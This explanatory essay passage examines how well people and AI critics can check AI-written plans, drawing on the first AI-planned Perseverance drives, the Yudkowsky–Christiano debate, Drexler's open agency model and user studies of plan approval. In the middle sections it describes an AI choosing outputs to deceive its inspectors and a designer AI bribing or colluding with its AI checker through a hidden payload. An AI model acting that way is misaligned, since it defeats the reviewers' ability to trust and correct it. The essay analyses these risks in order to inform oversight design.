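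Random tests take less work but prove less. If a plan fails from 1% of its possible starting states, 300 random tests will miss the problem about 5% of the time. If it fails from one state in a million, they will almost certainly miss it.

### A planned drive on Mars

NASA combined simulation with human review in December 2025, when its Perseverance rover made the first AI-planned drives on another planet. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover, describes the drives in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The AI used images taken from orbit and data about the slope of the ground to identify bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features. It then generated a path with waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

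The AI was Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds details missing from JPL's account. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers had developed for earlier Mars rovers.

Signal delay is a strong reason to approve a whole plan at once on Mars. A signal took about twenty minutes to travel each way. Even with a constant connection, approving every ten-metre segment of the second drive would have added nearly 17 hours of waiting to a drive that took two and a half hours.

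Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic describes a broader check that also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route.

People then made what Anthropic calls minor changes. For example, pictures from the ground, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the rover's drivers split the route more precisely there. Human reviewers can improve a plan in this way when they have information that the planner lacked. JPL's account doesn't mention any corrections, and its introduction says the AI created a safe route "without the input of human route planners". Both accounts can be right if this refers to the route as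 Claude first wrote it.

The engineers had inspected the waypoints but not the exact path of the wheels, because the plan left some movements to be decided during the drive. An animation published by JPL shows the path options the rover was evaluating as it drove, and Anthropic explains that a system called AutoNav helps it steer around obstacles between waypoints. ScienceAlert's *NASA rover drove across Mars without human control for two days* also describes the rover's own navigation taking over once it had the waypoints.

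Two successful drives are too few to show how often this process would let a bad route through. Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports a comparison with routes that human planners drew for the same ground.

### Can people check a plan they could not have written?

JPL's drivers could improve Claude's route because they understood rover driving at least as well as Claude did. Yudkowsky is concerned with planners that understand much more than their readers. His argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022) can be put like this:

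1. A plan that achieves something far beyond human ability relies on facts that people don't know.
2. To work out everything the plan would do, a reader has to know those facts.

*Conclusion:* people can't tell from reading such a plan whether its consequences will be good.

Yudkowsky argues that someone from the thirteenth century could study the complete design of an air conditioner and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because it relies on physical laws that nobody knew then. He also warns that a sufficiently capable AI could choose its outputs to deceive the people inspecting them. He concludes that if people can understand all the effects of an AI's plan before it runs, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that area.

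Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, called this claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks it conflicts with practical experience in almost every area of research and development, where checking a result is much easier than producing it. He mostly states his disagreement without arguing for it in detail, and adds that his main hopes for making AI safe don't depend on this point.

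Everyday examples support him. Many people can follow a mathematical proof that they could never have found, and a buyer can test a computer chip without knowing how to design one. But checking can fail even when nobody is trying to deceive the reader. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood didn't point out the mistake in it until eleven years later.

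The chip also differs from a plan because the buyer can test it by switching it on. The thirteenth-century reader could likewise have built the air conditioner and felt the cold air. Both would be learning from feedback instead of inspection. This works for a machine that someone can switch off again, but not for a plan whose first test would be its only run.

The idea that checking is easier also comes partly from computer science. NP is a class of problems for which a computer can quickly verify a proposed solution, even though finding one may take a very long time. *My AI model delta compared to Christiano* argues that people who think about such problems come to expect checking to be easier in general, although they are looking only at problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. A computer can quickly validate a short plan against a given model, but it can't check in the same way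 whether the plan has effects we would regret, because nobody has written down what would count as a correct answer.

Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest when applied to unwanted effects. A reader can confirm that a plan uses only permitted tools without understanding why it works, and can sometimes test parts of the plan to confirm that it reaches its goal. Neither check rules out a harmful side effect that depends on something the reader doesn't know.

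The reliability of an approval also depends heavily on how many of the proposed plans are bad. Suppose a reviewer approves 95% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. If half of all proposed plans are good, about 10% of the approved plans are bad. If only one in a hundred is good, about 91% of the plans the same reviewer approves are bad. The second case resembles the dialogue about curing cancer, in which most of the plans that would work were harmful.

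A reviewer is more likely to approve a bad plan if the planner can keep resubmitting it. If each new version independently has a 10% chance of approval, the reviewer has a 90% chance of approving at least one of 22 versions. Comparing many alternatives, normally an advantage of having complete plans, can then lead the reviewer to approve a bad one.

### Giving the criticism to other systems

AI systems can help people check plans. Christiano expects AI systems to become useful for finding problems with proposals before those systems become catastrophically dangerous. In 2023, Drexler included such help in a general design he called the open agency model. In this design, generative models write a variety of proposals, a variety of critics help people choose between them, and separate agents carry out the chosen actions as bounded tasks.

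Drexler notes that ordinary systems can follow the same pattern, and gives the example of travel planning, where the bounded task is making reservations. Three models might each write a plan for the trip, and other models could check the plans for hidden fees or connections that are too short. The traveller would read their comments and choose a plan, and the booking program would receive only that plan.

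Variety among the critics matters because critics that make the same mistakes add little. If each of three critics misses a particular flaw 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in fewer than 1% of cases, compared with 20% if they always make the same mistakes.

Critics might also cooperate with the planner. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines one AI checking another's design for tiny machines. The designer could promise the checker half of everything it gains, or hide something in the design that would carry out this bargain and that only the checker could recognise. The scenario assumes AIs far beyond human ability, and the promise works only if the checker can verify that the designer will keep it. A program that compares hotel prices with a limit can't make such a bargain, which is a reason to use simple software for any check it can do.

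A commenter on *The open agency model* raised a different objection, that a system can drift in a bad direction even if all its parts are well behaved, as a company made up of good people sometimes does. The commenter also doubted that such a system's goals would be easy to change, since corporations and even ant colonies can be very persistent. The risk seems greatest when the results of one plan shape the next proposal, which makes the whole arrangement a closed loop even if people inspect every plan before it runs.

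### Do people recognise a helpful plan?

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people and models can pick the better of two plans. In the study, 126 people worked on 300 questions. Judging by the reported percentages, half were mathematics questions, and the rest were trivia questions that combined several facts. Language models had written two plans for each question. Participants first chose the plan they thought would help them more, then received one of the two at random and followed it step by step. They had a calculator or a search engine and three minutes per question.

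The measure of helpfulness was whether people answered correctly on the first try and how quickly, corrected for differences in skill. The plan that most people preferred was also the more helpful one for only 52% of the mathematics questions and 56% of the trivia questions, where chance would give 50%. People also did about equally well whether they received the plan they had personally chosen or the other one, so the result wasn't just due to different people needing different plans.

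Some flaws appeared only when people carried out the steps. For one trivia question, one plan included a step to find a director's "biggest box office hit", while the other included a step to find his "major films". Most people preferred the first plan, but searching for its exact wording led several people to an irrelevant page. In a basketball problem, most people preferred the plan that started by adding up the points for the whole season. Only 30% of those who received that plan answered correctly, compared with everyone who worked out the points per game.

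Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts and found that most errors came from carrying out a correct step badly. A reader could have checked every step of such a plan and found nothing wrong.

Models were not much better than people at judging plans. GPT-4o picked the plan that was more helpful to people 59% of the time in mathematics and 56% in trivia. The researchers also tested six reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers during training. These models picked the plan that was more helpful to a GPT-4o agent only 35–43% of the time, which is worse than chance. This result is a reason for caution about designs that rely on AI critics, although the reward models were trained to predict what people like rather than to find flaws.

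The researchers had checked the plans beforehand, and having a plan generally helped. The experiment therefore shows that people struggle to choose between two reasonable plans, but it provides less evidence about whether they would notice a dangerous one.

### What happens when people edit a plan?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied tasks much closer to the trip. Its 248 participants used an assistant based on GPT-3.5 for six simulated errands, including booking flights, paying a credit card bill and planning a holiday in Japan. Three of the assistant's plans were correct and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the assistant's actions as it carried out the plan, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

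All the participants said whether they trusted the plan. On average, the 127 who couldn't edit it trusted the flawed plans about 87% of the time, and the correct plans about 87% of the time too. The tasks differed in other ways, but people's trust was evidently almost no help in telling whether a plan was sound.

Letting people intervene had mixed results:

| What participants could change | Average plan quality (1–5) | Correct outcomes |
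|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 | 54% |
| The actions during execution | 3.8 | 53% |
| The plan | 3.6 | 47% |
| Both | 3.7 | 56% |

The differences in average outcomes weren't statistically significant. Editing lowered the quality of plans overall because people damaged plans that had been perfect. For instance, the score of the plan for setting two alarms fell from 5 to 4.3 among those who could edit it but not intervene later. Editing did help with a currency exchange. The original plan had put two transactions into one step, so the assistant always carried out only one of them. With editing, 10–13% of participants got both transactions done.

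Reading a plan can't reveal whether the assistant will carry it out correctly. For the holiday in Japan, the plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request during execution. Only 3–6% of attempts succeeded when nobody could correct its actions, compared with 22–23% when people could correct them through feedback.

The participants weren't spending their own money, and a person booking her own holiday might read the plan more carefully. But GPT-3.5 was already an old model in 2025, and a better one could write flawed plans that are harder to recognise.

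### One plan or a hundred approvals?

The alternative to reading a plan is often approving each action separately. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the plans it presented, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

The 97% might be reasonable, since most of the actions were probably safe. An experiment gives better evidence that people stop paying attention. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

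An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands and did not get worse during a session. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that check the default, and the testers were not protecting their own files. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a person clicking through dozens of requests provides little protection. The automated check works on one action at a time, so software doesn't need a complete plan to catch a command that is dangerous by itself.

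A user only has to review a single plan once, and the 39% suggests that people read plans more critically than individual requests. But a user may reject a plan because she wants a different feature or a shorter list of changes. Anthropic did not report a matching experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan, so it is unclear how many people would have noticed it.
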